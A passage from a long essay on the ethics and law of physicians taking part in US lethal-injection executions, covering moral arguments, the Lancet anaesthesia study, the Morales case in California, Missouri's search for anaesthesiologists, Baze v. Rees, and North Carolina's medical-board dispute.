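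David Waisel, writing in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings* in 2007, also argued that doctors should be free to take part to prevent suffering, and like Baum he set aside whether the death penalty is just. Litton, a law professor at the University of Missouri, thinks that question can't be set aside. He argues that if executions are just, doctors do nothing wrong by assisting, and sparing the prisoner pain is a good reason to do so. If executions are unjust, he argues, a doctor who helps is an accomplice to a wrong and has to show that preventing the pain justifies taking part.

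Litton thinks a doctor could sometimes be right to take part in an execution. He compares the doctor to a surgeon in a society that demands virginity of brides but not of grooms. A woman whose family may kill her if she fails a virginity test asks the surgeon to reconstruct her hymen. The operation helps sustain an unjust custom, but the surgeon may still be right to perform it.

### The case against

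Lee Black and Robert Sade, taking the AMA's side in *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, accepted that the argument for taking part to prevent pain was logical, but replied that it "cannot override the reality" that the injection kills someone. This mostly restates the disagreement, because Baum and Musso know that the injection kills and argue that it will do so whether or not a doctor takes part. Black and Sade also reported that the AMA had investigated cases itself, since no court or licensing board would, and had revoked one doctor's membership.

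A stronger objection is that a doctor's presence makes a killing look like a medical procedure and lends it medicine's reputation for kindness. Robert Truog and Troyen Brennan made this argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. (Brennan also contributed to the ethics chapter of *Breach of Trust*.) They wrote that doctors who helped with executions were "prostituting medical knowledge and skills" to serve the state. They compared this to the part doctors played under the Nazis, and said that the comparison, though often misused, was apt here.

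Baum replied that American voters had chosen the death penalty and that its prisoners had had trials. This answers the comparison with the Nazis but not the objection that doctors lend medicine's reputation to executions. Baum admitted that this was troubling but called it a problem with the death penalty, not with doctors. Litton points out that if the death penalty is wrong, making it look respectable is part of what the doctor does wrong. But Litton's own view also creates a difficulty for the AMA, which has no opinion on the death penalty. If executions are just, making the public more comfortable with them does no harm, so the AMA cannot rely heavily on this objection. It can still say that an execution is not medical treatment and should not be made to look like it. Truog himself has since argued this. BioEdge quotes him and two Harvard colleagues as writing that "regardless of whether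 execution is justified", it must never look like a medical procedure.

This explains a feature of the AMA's position that otherwise seems odd. Truog accepts that a doctor could join a firing squad (Boehnlein 2013, *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?*). The doctor would be firing a rifle as a citizen, whereas inserting a catheter uses a skill that society entrusted to the profession for healing.

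Opponents also argue that a doctor at an execution turns medical skill against the person it should serve. The AMA's ethics council argued that a patient who comes off a ventilator has usually chosen to, while a condemned prisoner has not chosen to die. Litton answers that the patient did not choose the disease either. The patient chooses what the doctor does about it, and a state could give prisoners the same choice by letting them decide whether to have a doctor present. Boehnlein objects that prisoners have no such choice now and cannot refuse the injection. That counts against the way states use doctors, but it doesn't rule out the arrangement Baum proposed.

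The AMA also fears that patients will stop trusting doctors, but there is little evidence of this. In 1998 a California appeal court ruled against 13 doctors who wanted to stop their colleagues from taking part, and found no evidence that doctors at executions had damaged patients' trust. Litton suggests that the AMA's ban may be one reason, because news stories about a doctor at an execution usually mention the ban and readers therefore see the doctor as an outlier. He concludes that legislators who support the death penalty should require medical professionals at executions, and that the AMA should keep forbidding its members to attend.

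### "If I refuse, someone worse will do it"

Musso and Baum both rely on an argument that people use well outside medicine. Set out in full, it goes:

1. The execution will go ahead whether or not this doctor helps.
2. If the doctor refuses, someone less skilled or less careful will do the job.
3. The prisoner will then probably suffer more.
4. So a doctor who cares about the prisoner should help.

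The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will do the work faster. By accepting, George would feed his family and slow the research. If only results matter, he should obviously take the job.

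Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, different from their responsibility for what others do if they stand aside. Telling George to drop the convictions he lives by, because of what some other chemist would do, is an attack on his integrity.

Musso opposes executions but helps with them because he thinks the prisoner would be worse off otherwise. His position is like that of George in Williams's example, had George taken the job. Dr. A and Dr. B had no objection to the death penalty, so Williams's argument gives them less reason to refuse. The AMA needs them to refuse for the sake of the profession's integrity rather than their own, and it is harder to see why a doctor who doesn't share the profession's view should put its integrity ahead of a prisoner's pain.

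Williams thought that other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but offers a traveller called Jim the chance to shoot one of them and save the rest. The villagers beg Jim to do it, and Williams thought Jim probably should. A prisoner who asks for a doctor is a little like those villagers, which makes Baum's condition important. But Jim would save nineteen lives, while the doctor can at best prevent some pain.

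Jonathan Glover examined the argument in terms of consequences in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), beginning with the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry, just as if each bandit had taken a whole bowl. By the same reasoning, a doctor who only watches the monitor during an execution would still share in the harm.

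Glover found it harder to dismiss the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. If a replacement would do exactly the same thing, refusing prevents no direct harm. Someone who judges by results has to look for indirect effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others.

Litton notes that someone who supplies a robber with a gun is legally an accomplice, even if the robber would have managed without it. On this view, a doctor who helps with an unjust execution can't escape blame by arguing that another doctor would have done it. The doctor has to show that taking part made things better for the prisoner.

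That depends on the state being able to replace a doctor who refused, and on the replacement being worse. In the cases from this period, these often weren't both true of the same execution. When Shansky and Dr. B refused, the states found other doctors and nurses, and nothing suggests that they were worse. Nobody as skilled was waiting to replace Dr. A, so his refusal might have stopped the execution, at least for that night.

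The argument is strongest when the team would go ahead without a doctor and do the job badly. In Arkansas in 1992, the team spent at least 45 minutes looking for a vein in Ricky Ray Rector and was preparing to cut into him to reach one. A doctor who found a vein at the start would have spared him a good deal of suffering. The argument applies even better to checking that a prisoner is unconscious before the paralytic is given, since a warden can do this badly and the execution will still go ahead. The argument can therefore justify taking part if the prisoner wants the doctor there, the state will certainly proceed, the substitute is worse, and the doctor can stop at the task that prevents pain. The last condition may be hard to meet, as Dr. A found when he agreed to watch a monitor and ended up putting a catheter into a prisoner's chest.

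If every doctor accepted the argument, the state could replace any doctor who refused with another just as skilled. The argument's second step, that the substitute would be less skilled, would then be false, and no doctor could claim to spare the prisoner anything by agreeing. But every execution would have a doctor and whatever respectability a doctor lends. If every doctor refused, the substitutes would be less skilled, but the state could no longer count on going ahead when a prisoner's veins were hard to access. An individual doctor therefore has the best case for helping when nearly all the others have refused, which is also when one more refusal is most likely to stop an execution.

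No state came close to facing a general refusal by doctors in these years. A quarter of the doctors who answered Farber's second survey were willing to do most of what the AMA forbade, and a state needs only one or two doctors for an execution.

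## 2006 to 2008: judges ask for anaesthetic skill and doctors refuse

Until 2006, states decided for themselves how much medical skill an execution needed. That year federal judges in California and Missouri asked for someone trained in anaesthesia, and neither state could provide one. Jamie Fellner of Human Rights Watch, quoted in *Judges Set Hurdles for Lethal Injection*, recalled that courts used to see prisoners' complaints about lethal injection as stalling tactics, partly because the prisoners had little evidence.

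### Evidence that prisoners might have been awake

In April 2005 Leonidas Koniaris and colleagues published a study of toxicology reports from 49 executions in four states in *The Lancet*, a British medical journal. In 21 cases (43 per cent), the blood held so little thiopental, the anaesthetic, that the prisoner might have been aware when staff injected the other two drugs. The study also found that the people injecting the anaesthetic in Texas and Virginia had no training and worked from another room, and that nobody monitored the anaesthesia, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Medical Journal The Lancet Inmates Probably Conscious During Lethal Injections*. Koniaris and colleagues argued that states should stop lethal injections because medical codes barred doctors from designing a protocol or helping to carry it out, so nobody could be certain that the anaesthesia was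 adequate.

The 43 per cent figure is weak because it assumes that drug levels in blood taken after death match those during the execution. Drugs can move between blood and tissue after death, so a low reading may follow an adequate dose. Two letters to the journal were printed under the study's own title, *Inadequate anaesthesia in lethal injection for execution* (2005). One concluded that the data did not support the figure. Everyone who signed it had agreed to advise public defenders in Oklahoma, so they were hardly partisans of lethal injection. In the other, a reviewer who had strongly backed publication described having second thoughts. The question remains open, and a recent review, *Postmortem Redistribution of Drugs Commonly Used in Rapid Sequence Induction for Anesthesia*, calls the evidence on thiopental inconclusive.

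A 2007 follow-up, *Lethal Injection for Execution*, avoided the problem by using execution records from North Carolina and California and scaling up doses from animals. It concluded, from a small number of cases, that thiopental might not keep a prisoner anaesthetised for the whole execution.

The *Lancet* study still helped to change the mind of Jeremy Fogel, a federal judge in California who had turned down two challenges to the state's three-drug protocol. Fogel (2008), in *In the Eye of the Storm*, recalled that the idea of a massive dose of thiopental failing had "made little intuitive sense" to him, but the study lent it some credence. Then two executions went badly. In December 2005 the team could not insert the backup line for Stanley "Tookie" Williams. In January 2006 it took twice the planned dose of potassium chloride to stop the heart of Clarence Ray Allen, who was 76 and had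 advanced heart disease.

When Michael Morales challenged the protocol that month, his experts relied on the prison's execution logs rather than the *Lancet* study, because the logs were better evidence. Thiopental should stop a person's breathing within a minute, but at six executions staff had recorded prisoners breathing for longer. Manuel Babbitt breathed for five minutes after the injection began, and Allen for nine.

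The state's expert, Mark Dershwitz, had calculated that more than 99.999999999999 per cent of people would be unconscious within sixty seconds. He now suggested that the staff had mistaken movements of the chest wall for breaths. Fogel accepted that this might be right but would not dismiss the logs. Dershwitz's calculation applied only once the drug was in the bloodstream, and Morales's lawyers doubted that the prison was reliably getting it there.

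### Two options for California

Morales had raped and murdered Terri Winchell, who was 17, in 1981. The state planned to execute him at 12:01 a.m. on 21 February 2006. A week before, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Conditionally Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2006), Fogel ruled that the execution could go ahead if the state did one of two things:

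- use only barbiturates, which would remove the drugs that could cause pain;
- have somebody with training and experience in general anaesthesia examine Morales and verify that he was unconscious before the other drugs went in.

If the state did neither, a stay would follow automatically, with a hearing in May.

The order did not require this person to be a doctor, and it allowed a prison employee to do the job in clothing that hid their identity. According to Human Rights Watch's *Case Study*, the state first proposed the warden. A spokesman for the state's attorney general, asked about the warden's qualifications, said the warden was not qualified by a medical standard, "but yes to a lay-person standard". Fogel rejected the proposal. The day after his order, the state told him it had found two anaesthesiologists.

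California needed an anaesthesiologist mainly because it wanted a faster execution. It could have avoided the need for one by using the barbiturate alone, but the spokesman told Human Rights Watch that this would take too long. The state had suggested to Fogel that such an execution might last 45 minutes, but offered no evidence. *Concerns about lethal injection pain* (2006) quotes another argument against the single drug, that witnesses and staff would find it hard to wait for the heart to stop.

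Neither side had raised medical ethics in Fogel's court, but medical bodies now did so immediately. The American Society of Anesthesiologists declared that "Physicians are healers, not executioners", according to California Healthline's *Anesthesiologist Decline to Supervise Execution After Criticism*. Kram's *AMA Opposes Physician Involvement in Executions* (2006) reproduces a statement of 17 February in which the AMA said it was "alarmed" that Fogel had disregarded doctors' ethical obligations by ordering procedures that involved them. This was a little unfair to Fogel, who had offered the state a way to do without doctors. Jackson's *From Letheon to Lethal Injection* (2006) quotes Robert Truog, who served on the anaesthesiologists' ethics committee, on the profession's reasoning. He said that an execution "lies far outside the medical sphere" and that a doctor who helps with one does nothing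 for medicine as a moral community.

The state's medical board, which could have threatened the two doctors' licences, declined to consider the matter. Its spokesperson said that executions were lawful in California and that the law on medical practice did not prohibit doctors from taking part.

### The night of 20 February

The two anaesthesiologists did not expect to do much. Robert Singler, from Napa, had reluctantly agreed to take part because a friend in the corrections department asked him. The other, whom court papers call Anesthesiologist 2, testified that the same official had promised him, "You would have no responsibilities." *The Chaos Behind California Executions* (Dolan and Weinstein, 2006) reports that the warden had let him arrange to stand in a side room so that he would not have to watch. Meanwhile, the state's lawyers were assuring Fogel that the doctors would make sure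 Morales stayed unconscious.

Morales's lawyers appealed, arguing among other things that a doctor who could only watch would be useless if Morales woke up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in *Morales v. Hickman* (2006), dated 19 February, but addressed that argument. The judges read Fogel's order as giving the doctors authority to take "all medically appropriate steps", alone or with the injection team, to make Morales unconscious again. Their reading of the order led to the execution being stopped.

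Prison officials gave the doctors copies of the opinion on the evening of Monday 20 February, three or four hours before the execution. Both said almost at once that they could not go on. Morales had been in a cell next to the execution chamber since about 6 p.m. At about 10 p.m. Fogel's staff attorney phoned him at home. The state wanted a short order clarifying the doctors' duties, Morales's lawyers objected to anything except a stay, and three appeal judges were standing by to review whatever Fogel did. Fogel found the doctors' surprise perplexing, because the lawyers had argued about exactly those duties in front of him.

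An hour before the set time, the prison announced a delay so that the doctors could have more training "in order to understand their roles", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Execution of Killer-Rapist Is Delayed*. But at 2:30 a.m. a prison spokesman, Vernell Crittendon, read out a statement from the doctors saying that intervening if Morales woke up or showed pain "would clearly be medically unethical". NPR broadcast the statement in *California Indefinitely Postpones Execution* (Silberner, 2006).

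In another part of the statement that American Medical News (2006) printed, the doctors said they had hoped for "a positive role", verifying that the execution was humane. The AMA's rule already forbade that. Singler and his colleague were willing to break the rule by watching, but not by giving more anaesthetic to a man who was waking up so that the execution could continue.

At about 2:45 a.m. the state announced that it would use thiopental alone after all, at 7:30 that evening. Fogel heard an hour of argument by telephone in the morning. Shortly before 3 p.m. he allowed the execution on the condition that someone licensed by California to inject drugs into a vein do so in the chamber, directly into the line in Morales's arm. He set this condition because nobody had had time to work out how a single-drug execution would go.

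A nurse could have met that condition, and California already used nurses at executions. But its staff normally pushed the syringes from the next room, out of sight. Late that afternoon the state gave up. "We are unable to have a licensed medical professional come forward", Crittendon said in the Associated Press's *California delays execution* (2006). Fogel notes that it remains in dispute whether the state could not find anyone or chose not to. The death warrant expired at 11:59 p.m. Crittendon said that Morales smiled and thanked him. Winchell's mother, Barbara Christian, said it felt as though the family had been "punched in the stomach".

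A week later Singler attended a meeting at the governor's office. By Fogel's account, one of the two anaesthesiologists there recommended dropping the paralytic and the potassium. The officials instead decided on what they called a "tweak" of the doses. In September Singler testified at a hearing as the state's main medical expert. He told the court that Robert Massie, whom California executed in 2001, may well have been awake when he received the potassium, though the log was too poor to be sure.

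In December, Judge Fogel (2006) concluded in *Morales v. Tilton* that California's use of lethal injection was "broken, but it can be fixed". A former leader of the execution team, who was responsible for the anaesthetic, thiopental, had been disciplined for smuggling drugs into the prison. A nurse who mixed the thiopental testified, "We don't have training, really." The chamber was too dim for the team to tell whether a prisoner was conscious.

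Even so, Fogel did not think the Constitution necessarily required a medical professional at executions. He reasoned that the more reliably the state could deliver the anaesthetic and check that it had worked, the less it needed a medical professional.

California has not executed anyone since the doctors withdrew. Their withdrawal caused the first delay, but other obstacles prolonged it. In 2008 a state appeal court struck down the revised protocol because the corrections department had skipped the required public notice and comment, according to Prison Legal News' *California's Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA*. In 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium.

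### Missouri writes to 298 anaesthesiologists

Missouri already had a surgeon, Alan Doerhoff, who mixed the drugs for its executions. In February 2006, the courts halted the execution of Michael Taylor, condemned for murdering a 15-year-old girl, hours before it was due so that they could hear his challenge to the method. Doerhoff's testimony, given as "John Doe I", became the main evidence against the state. He admitted that he was dyslexic but denied having made mistakes in the death chamber, and said that his mistakes elsewhere were "not medically crucial". But Larry Crawford, the state's corrections director, testified that Doerhoff had given prisoners a low dose of anaesthetic, according to JURIST's *Federal judge halts Missouri executions pending lethal injection changes* (2006). Some received 2.5 grams of thiopental, half the usual dose.

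On 26 June Judge Fernando Gaitan halted all executions in Missouri. He was "gravely concerned" that a man who confused numbers was measuring out the drugs. He ordered the state to use a board-certified anaesthesiologist, who had to certify that the prisoner was unconscious. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Crawford*, the state also had to buy monitoring equipment, plan for emergencies and audit its staff. It had until 15 July to submit its new procedures.

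Crawford began looking for an anaesthesiologist at once and asked 37 other states for help. Wittenauer's *Anesthesiologists unwilling to assist in Missouri executions* reports that, two days after the order, Crawford said anaesthesiologists feared crossing an ethical line and that they could lose their practice for it. Two days after Crawford's statement, Orin Guidry advised the 40,000 members of the American Society of Anesthesiologists to "steer clear".

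The state reported in a court filing on 14 July that it had written to 298 board-certified anaesthesiologists in Missouri and southern Illinois, asking whether they would take part. The Los Angeles Times' *Missouri Says It Can't Find Execution Doctor* quotes the filing: "To this date, no one has accepted." The state's lawyers had a motive to stress the failure, since they were asking Gaitan to drop the requirement, and the doctors had less than three weeks to reply. In Farber's second survey, 41 per cent of respondents were willing to help in some way, but Missouri was offering a real job to members of one specialty, whose president had just told them to refuse it.

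The state instead proposed that "qualified medical personnel" look for movement, touch the prisoner's eyelashes and speak to him, and give more thiopental if he responded. A doctor would attend if possible, but an emergency medical technician might have to fill some of the medical roles. Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University who studies execution methods, called the plan "pretty vague" about who these people would be. Gaitan rejected the revised protocol that autumn.

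In June 2007 a federal appeals court reversed the Missouri judge's ruling and held that the written protocol was good enough, according to Prison Legal News' *Federal Judge Orders Missouri to Amend Its Lethal Injection Protocol*. JURIST's *Missouri lethal injection procedures ruled constitutional* (2007) reported that this removed the requirement for an anaesthesiologist. The legislature passed a law that year to protect the identities of the state's execution staff. Alper noted that by 2009 prison officials had announced that they had found new doctors.

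### Prisoners' lawyers ask for doctors

In these cases, lawyers trying to prevent executions argued that a doctor had to be present, while the states argued that no doctor would come. The medical associations wanted doctors to stay away, which helped the prisoners only as long as judges insisted on having a doctor there.

The states suspected that opponents of the death penalty wanted courts to require licensed professionals because medical ethics forbade them to take part. A spokesman for California's attorney general said so in 2006. The suspicion had some basis. Morales's lawyers complained that the execution team had no medical training, then fought the plan to bring in anaesthesiologists. When Fogel asked both sides to suggest improvements to the protocol, Morales's lawyers declined, saying that designing it was the state's job. Fogel understood why, since Morales's main interest was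 to delay or avoid his execution.

But the lawyers' argument was sound as long as states used a paralytic. The lawyers said states could avoid the problem by giving up both the paralytic and the potassium.

Some doctors did take part in executions. A doctor had attended every lethal injection in California, watching the prisoner's vital signs from outside the chamber, and Doerhoff had taken part in Missouri's executions. The states could find doctors willing to work quietly on the prison's terms, but not an anaesthesiologist who would accept responsibility, under a court order, for keeping a prisoner unconscious while he was killed.

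### Why these refusals stopped executions

Earlier refusals, such as Ron Shansky's in Illinois, had not stopped executions because the state could turn to other doctors. In the 2006 cases a judge had specified anaesthetic skill, so the state could not use just anyone who was willing. In Morales's case the warrant was also valid for only 24 hours, and the doctors withdrew about three hours before it took effect. If they had refused a month earlier, California could have prepared a single-drug execution or looked for somebody else. Missouri had nearly three weeks to search and also failed, which suggests that the required skill mattered more than the deadline.

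Neither judge would accept a substitute. Fogel turned down the warden, and Gaitan turned down Missouri's unnamed medical personnel. A federal judge in North Carolina was more flexible. In April 2006 the judge ordered the state to have people present with enough medical training to ensure that Willie Brown was unconscious, Human Rights Watch reported. The state proposed using a brain-wave monitor instead. The judge accepted it, and the state executed Brown two weeks after the order.

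By the autumn of 2007, 16 of the 38 states with the death penalty had put executions on hold, mostly because of objections to lethal injection, according to Relias Media's *Doctors at executions*. Not all of them were waiting for a doctor to take part, but the use of lethal injection now depended on what the Supreme Court would require.

### *Baze v. Rees*

Two Kentucky prisoners, Ralph Baze and Thomas Bowling, asked the Court to set a single standard for judging execution protocols. It took the case in September 2007. Denno told American Medical News (*North Carolina medical board can't discipline doctors for execution work*, 2007) that she doubted the justices would require doctors, because that would force one profession to help carry out the harshest punishment. On 16 April 2008 the Court upheld Kentucky's three-drug protocol by seven votes to two, without requiring doctors to take part.

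The seven justices disagreed on their reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the leading opinion, which two other justices joined. He held that a prisoner must show a substantial risk of serious harm, and that a slightly safer alternative is not enough. The alternative must be feasible and readily adopted, and it must significantly reduce a substantial risk of severe pain. Roberts rejected the test used by Fogel and Gaitan, who had asked whether the risk was *unnecessary*. That test favours prisoners, because almost any risk that a skilled person could remove is unnecessary.

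Roberts was also satisfied with Kentucky's staff. The people who inserted the intravenous lines needed at least a year's professional experience in a job such as phlebotomist or paramedic, and they practised regularly. The warden and deputy warden stayed in the chamber to watch for problems with the line. Baze and Bowling also wanted a trained person to monitor the anaesthesia. Roberts answered that Kentucky law and the anaesthesiologists' own ethical guidelines both barred anaesthesiologists from taking part, so demanding one was in effect an argument against the whole procedure. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined him, added that a safeguard is not feasible if it depends on professionals whose ethics forbid them to provide it.

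In 2006 doctors' refusal to take part had stopped executions because judges required their skill. Under *Baze* that refusal became a reason for judges not to require it, since a state could more easily argue that it could not be expected to find an anaesthesiologist when the profession was firmly opposed.

In a dissent joined only by Justice David Souter, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that Kentucky could at least have had someone call the prisoner's name, brush his eyelashes and apply a painful stimulus before the second drug. These checks don't require a doctor, and Missouri had offered to do much the same.

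Roberts wrote in *Baze* that a state with a protocol substantially similar to Kentucky's would also meet his standard. Five days after that ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Taylor's appeal in *Taylor v. Crawford* (2008), which left Missouri free to execute him without an anaesthesiologist. On 6 May, Georgia carried out the first execution since *Baze*.

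## 2007 to 2009: medical boards lose the power to discipline participants

The anaesthesiologists who withdrew from Michael Morales's execution in 2006 faced no threat from California's medical board, which had declined to consider the matter. In January 2007, however, North Carolina's board warned doctors that helping with an execution could bring discipline, and the state then could not find a doctor who would do it. A judge overruled the board that September, and the state's Supreme Court agreed with him in 2009. For more than a decade, courts and legislatures elsewhere had been preventing medical boards from disciplining doctors who took part in executions.

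### Complaints before 2007

Illinois passed its safe harbor law because of a complaint about John Wayne Gacy's 1994 execution, but the law protected any doctor who helped with a later one. Other states soon passed their own, according to Alper. The Arkansas Code's *Disciplinary or corrective measures* (2018), for example, provides that "any assistance rendered with any execution" by a licensed health care professional "shall not be cause for any disciplinary or corrective measures" by a state board. It names physicians, nurses and pharmacists, so a pharmacist who prepares the drugs has the same protection as a doctor who injects them. A second sentence also makes it an exclusionary statute by declaring that killing a prisoner with these drugs is not the practice of medicine.

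A legislature has reason to pass both sentences. The second, which declares that an execution isn't medicine, may leave a board with some power, because some boards can punish misconduct outside a professional's practice. The first removes that power. The second also protects people without a medical licence, who might otherwise be practising medicine illegally when they insert a catheter.

Courts reached much the same result without such laws. The 13 California doctors who sued over their colleagues' part in executions sought a declaration that those colleagues should lose their licences. In *Thorburn v. Department of Corrections* (1998), the state's Court of Appeal noted that the penal code appeared to authorise doctors at executions. It reasoned that the legislature could not have provided for these doctors and also exposed them to discipline for "engaging in lawful conduct".

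In 2004, a lawyer, two doctors and a chaplain complained to Kentucky's medical board that Governor Ernie Fletcher, a licensed physician, could not sign a death warrant without breaking the AMA's rule. The warrant was for Thomas Bowling, later one of the two prisoners in *Baze v. Rees*. The board unanimously dismissed the complaint because Fletcher had signed as governor and not as a doctor.

Arthur Zitrin, a psychiatrist who opposed the death penalty, had defended the Kentucky complaint in a newspaper article. In 2005 he led a group of doctors who asked Georgia's medical board to investigate a doctor who had admitted taking part in several executions. The board refused, and the group sued. The trial judge was unimpressed by the AMA's code, calling the association "simply a membership organization" and guessing that fewer than half of Georgia's doctors belonged to it. Zitrin lost there and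 in the state's Court of Appeals in 2007, although the appeals court acknowledged that the board's position guaranteed no Georgia doctor would face discipline for an execution. The case ended in January 2008, when the Georgia Supreme Court ruled that the doctors had no standing to bring it, according to American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009).

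In both California and Georgia, outsiders wanted a court to declare that participating doctors could be disciplined, but the boards themselves had not tried to punish anyone. Alper considers it clear that courts cannot review a board's decision not to discipline a participating doctor. He cites Nadia Sawicki, whose 2008 article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* examined what safe harbor laws mean for the profession. *Thorburn* suggested that a board that did try to punish these doctors would also fail.

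### North Carolina's board issues a warning

North Carolina's dispute grew out of Willie Brown's case in April 2006, in which a federal judge, Malcolm Howard, wanted trained people to make sure that Brown was unconscious. The state offered a brain-wave monitor. According to the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board* (2009), the state also promised that a licensed nurse and a licensed physician would read the monitor, and Howard said that this plan satisfied him.

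That month the medical board received a complaint that a doctor was about to take part in an execution. It investigated and found the complaint baseless, but doctors kept asking the board for guidance. In August, *North Carolina considers limits on physicians' role in executions* (O'Reilly, 2006) reported that the board had a draft policy, apparently the first of its kind in the country.

The board adopted the policy on 18 January 2007. It declared that taking part in an execution departed from medical ethics, which is a ground for discipline under state law, and it endorsed the AMA's rule except where that conflicted with state law. The two conflicted over attendance, because a 1909 law required the prison's "surgeon or physician" to be present at every execution, while the AMA forbids doctors even to attend in a professional role. The board therefore promised not to discipline a doctor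 merely for being present, but it warned that "any verbal or physical activity" beyond what the law required might bring discipline if it facilitated the execution.

*Medical board decision suspends executions in NC* (2007) reports that three executions in North Carolina were stopped within three weeks. The medical board's decision was only part of the reason. On 25 January a state court halted executions because the corrections department had changed its protocol without approval from the governor and the Council of State, a group of senior elected officials.

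The department got that approval on 6 February, for a protocol that contradicted the board's policy. A doctor would attend each execution, "monitor the essential body functions" of the prisoner and immediately report any sign of undue pain to the warden, who would then stop the execution. After the anaesthetic, the warden would pause to check the brain-wave monitor. A reading below 60 meant the prisoner was very probably unconscious. If it was 60 or above, the staff would repeat the dose until it fell below 60. Nurses, physician assistants and paramedics could insert the lines and give the drugs. The protocol therefore needed a doctor only to monitor the prisoner and certify the death, but monitoring a prisoner's vital signs is on the AMA's list of forbidden acts.

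Marvin Polk, the warden of Central Prison in Raleigh, had helped run 31 lethal injections as warden or deputy warden. In an affidavit attached to the North Carolina Department of Correction's *Complaint* (2007), he swore that every doctor he had asked had refused to risk discipline by taking part. On 6 March, three days before the date set for Allen Holman's execution, the department sued the state medical board and told the court it could not carry out the sentence. The court cancelled the execution and ordered the state not to set a new date until it could meet the protocol's requirements, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

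The threat worked because of an unusual combination of rules. State law required a doctor in the room, and the board would not discipline a doctor who was there but did nothing. But the department had told a federal judge that a doctor would monitor Brown, and its new protocol required the same. In a state that merely permitted doctors at executions, the warden could have gone ahead with nurses and paramedics.

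Polk's affidavit is weaker evidence about doctors in general. He had approached doctors who worked for the prison system or its contractors, a small group with its own reasons to refuse. A doctor who disliked the job for some other reason could also have used the board as a convenient excuse.

WRAL's *Medical Board* reported that the board told the court no doctor had ever taken part in a lethal injection in the state in a way that conflicted with board policy. If so, the doctor at Brown's execution had not done the monitoring that the state had promised Howard. Polk, however, swore that a doctor's involvement had helped make the earlier executions constitutional. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the courts did not take evidence on what the doctors had done.

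### What "present" means

JURIST's *North Carolina medical board can't discipline execution doctors* reported that Judge Donald Stephens ruled against the board on 21 September 2007. He held that the 1909 legislature had wanted a doctor at executions to do medical work, which included preventing unnecessary pain and pronouncing death. He allowed that the board's policy might be "humane and noble", but said only the legislature could make such a decision. Although he held that the doctor was there to do medical work, he also declared that an execution is not a medical procedure, so in his view medical regulators could not regulate it.

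The state's Supreme Court upheld his order on 1 May 2009 by four votes to three. Justice Edward Brady wrote for the majority that the main issue was the meaning of "present" in the 1909 law.

The board had based its argument on the law's history. In 1909 the state replaced hanging by county sheriffs with an electric chair at Central Prison, and the board said the legislature wanted a doctor there only to certify the death. Nobody then had equipment for monitoring a prisoner. When the state adopted lethal injection in 1983, a Senate committee decided not to require a physician to give the drugs. The board added that the corrections department itself had read the law this way for two decades.

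Brady thought the law's wording was clear enough that the committee's decision and the department's past reading did not matter. He answered the point about 1909 by noting that doctors certify deaths every day without having watched them, so the legislature would not have needed a doctor at the execution if it had wanted only a certificate. He added that a doctor in 1909 could recognise suffering without a machine. Lawyers and clergy may attend executions in their professional roles, and Brady found it "simply illogical" that only the doctor should have to stand there doing nothing.

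He also reasoned that the legislature had created the board and written the death penalty law, so letting the board punish doctors merely for taking part would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly".

Brady's point about certifying deaths is sound, but it doesn't establish what else the doctor had to do. The 1909 law did not mention monitoring, and the board had already promised not to discipline any doctor who did only what that law required. The argument from rank is stronger because it would apply to any board in a state whose legislature clearly gave doctors a task at executions. North Carolina's legislature had not been clear, which is why the justices divided.

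Brady also defended the protocol on ethical grounds. He wrote that a doctor who watches for pain, and whose warning stops the execution, is keeping the oath to do no harm. This resembles Baum's case for taking part, which the AMA had rejected. In a statement printed in American Medical News, AMA president Nancy Nielsen objected that the justices seemed to think they could set doctors' ethics in place of the profession. The majority did not need the ethical argument, because if the legislature outranks the board, the board cannot discipline the doctor whether or not the conduct is ethical.

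Justice Robin Hudson dissented, joined by Chief Justice Sarah Parker and Justice Patricia Timmons-Goodson. The law let the board discipline doctors for breaching medical ethics "in the course of the physician's practice or otherwise", so she reasoned that it made no difference whether an execution was a medical procedure. She read the board's policy as a non-binding warning that was consistent with the 1909 law because the policy let doctors be present. The department's own lawyers had told the trial court that the policy "changes nothing". In her view, the department had created the conflict by promising a federal judge that a doctor would monitor prisoners, then writing that promise into the protocol after the board had issued its policy.

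Hudson also thought the court should have waited for a real case, such as one in which a doctor attended an execution and then received notice of discipline. The board had not disciplined anyone. Only the department's own assertions in the record indicated that doctors were refusing because of the policy, rather than because they opposed the death penalty or disliked the new role. She doubted that lifting the threat of discipline would make any doctor willing to participate, because the AMA's rule would still stand.

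Nobody could test that doubt, because executions did not resume. American Medical News reported that Stephens's ruling did not restart them in 2007 because five prisoners had their own challenges to the protocol pending. After the 2009 decision, a prisoners' suit over the Council of State's approval kept executions on hold, and 163 people were on death row, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation*. As of 2021, the state had not executed anyone since August 2006, for reasons the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes as unrelated to the case. The board's threat stopped Holman's execution but explains little of the long halt that followed.

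Tom Mansfield, the board's legal director, told American Medical News that he saw no basis for a federal appeal and that the board might be "simply stuck with this decision". Deborah Denno expected the decision to discourage other boards, which had mostly been passive anyway.

### Alper's three hurdles

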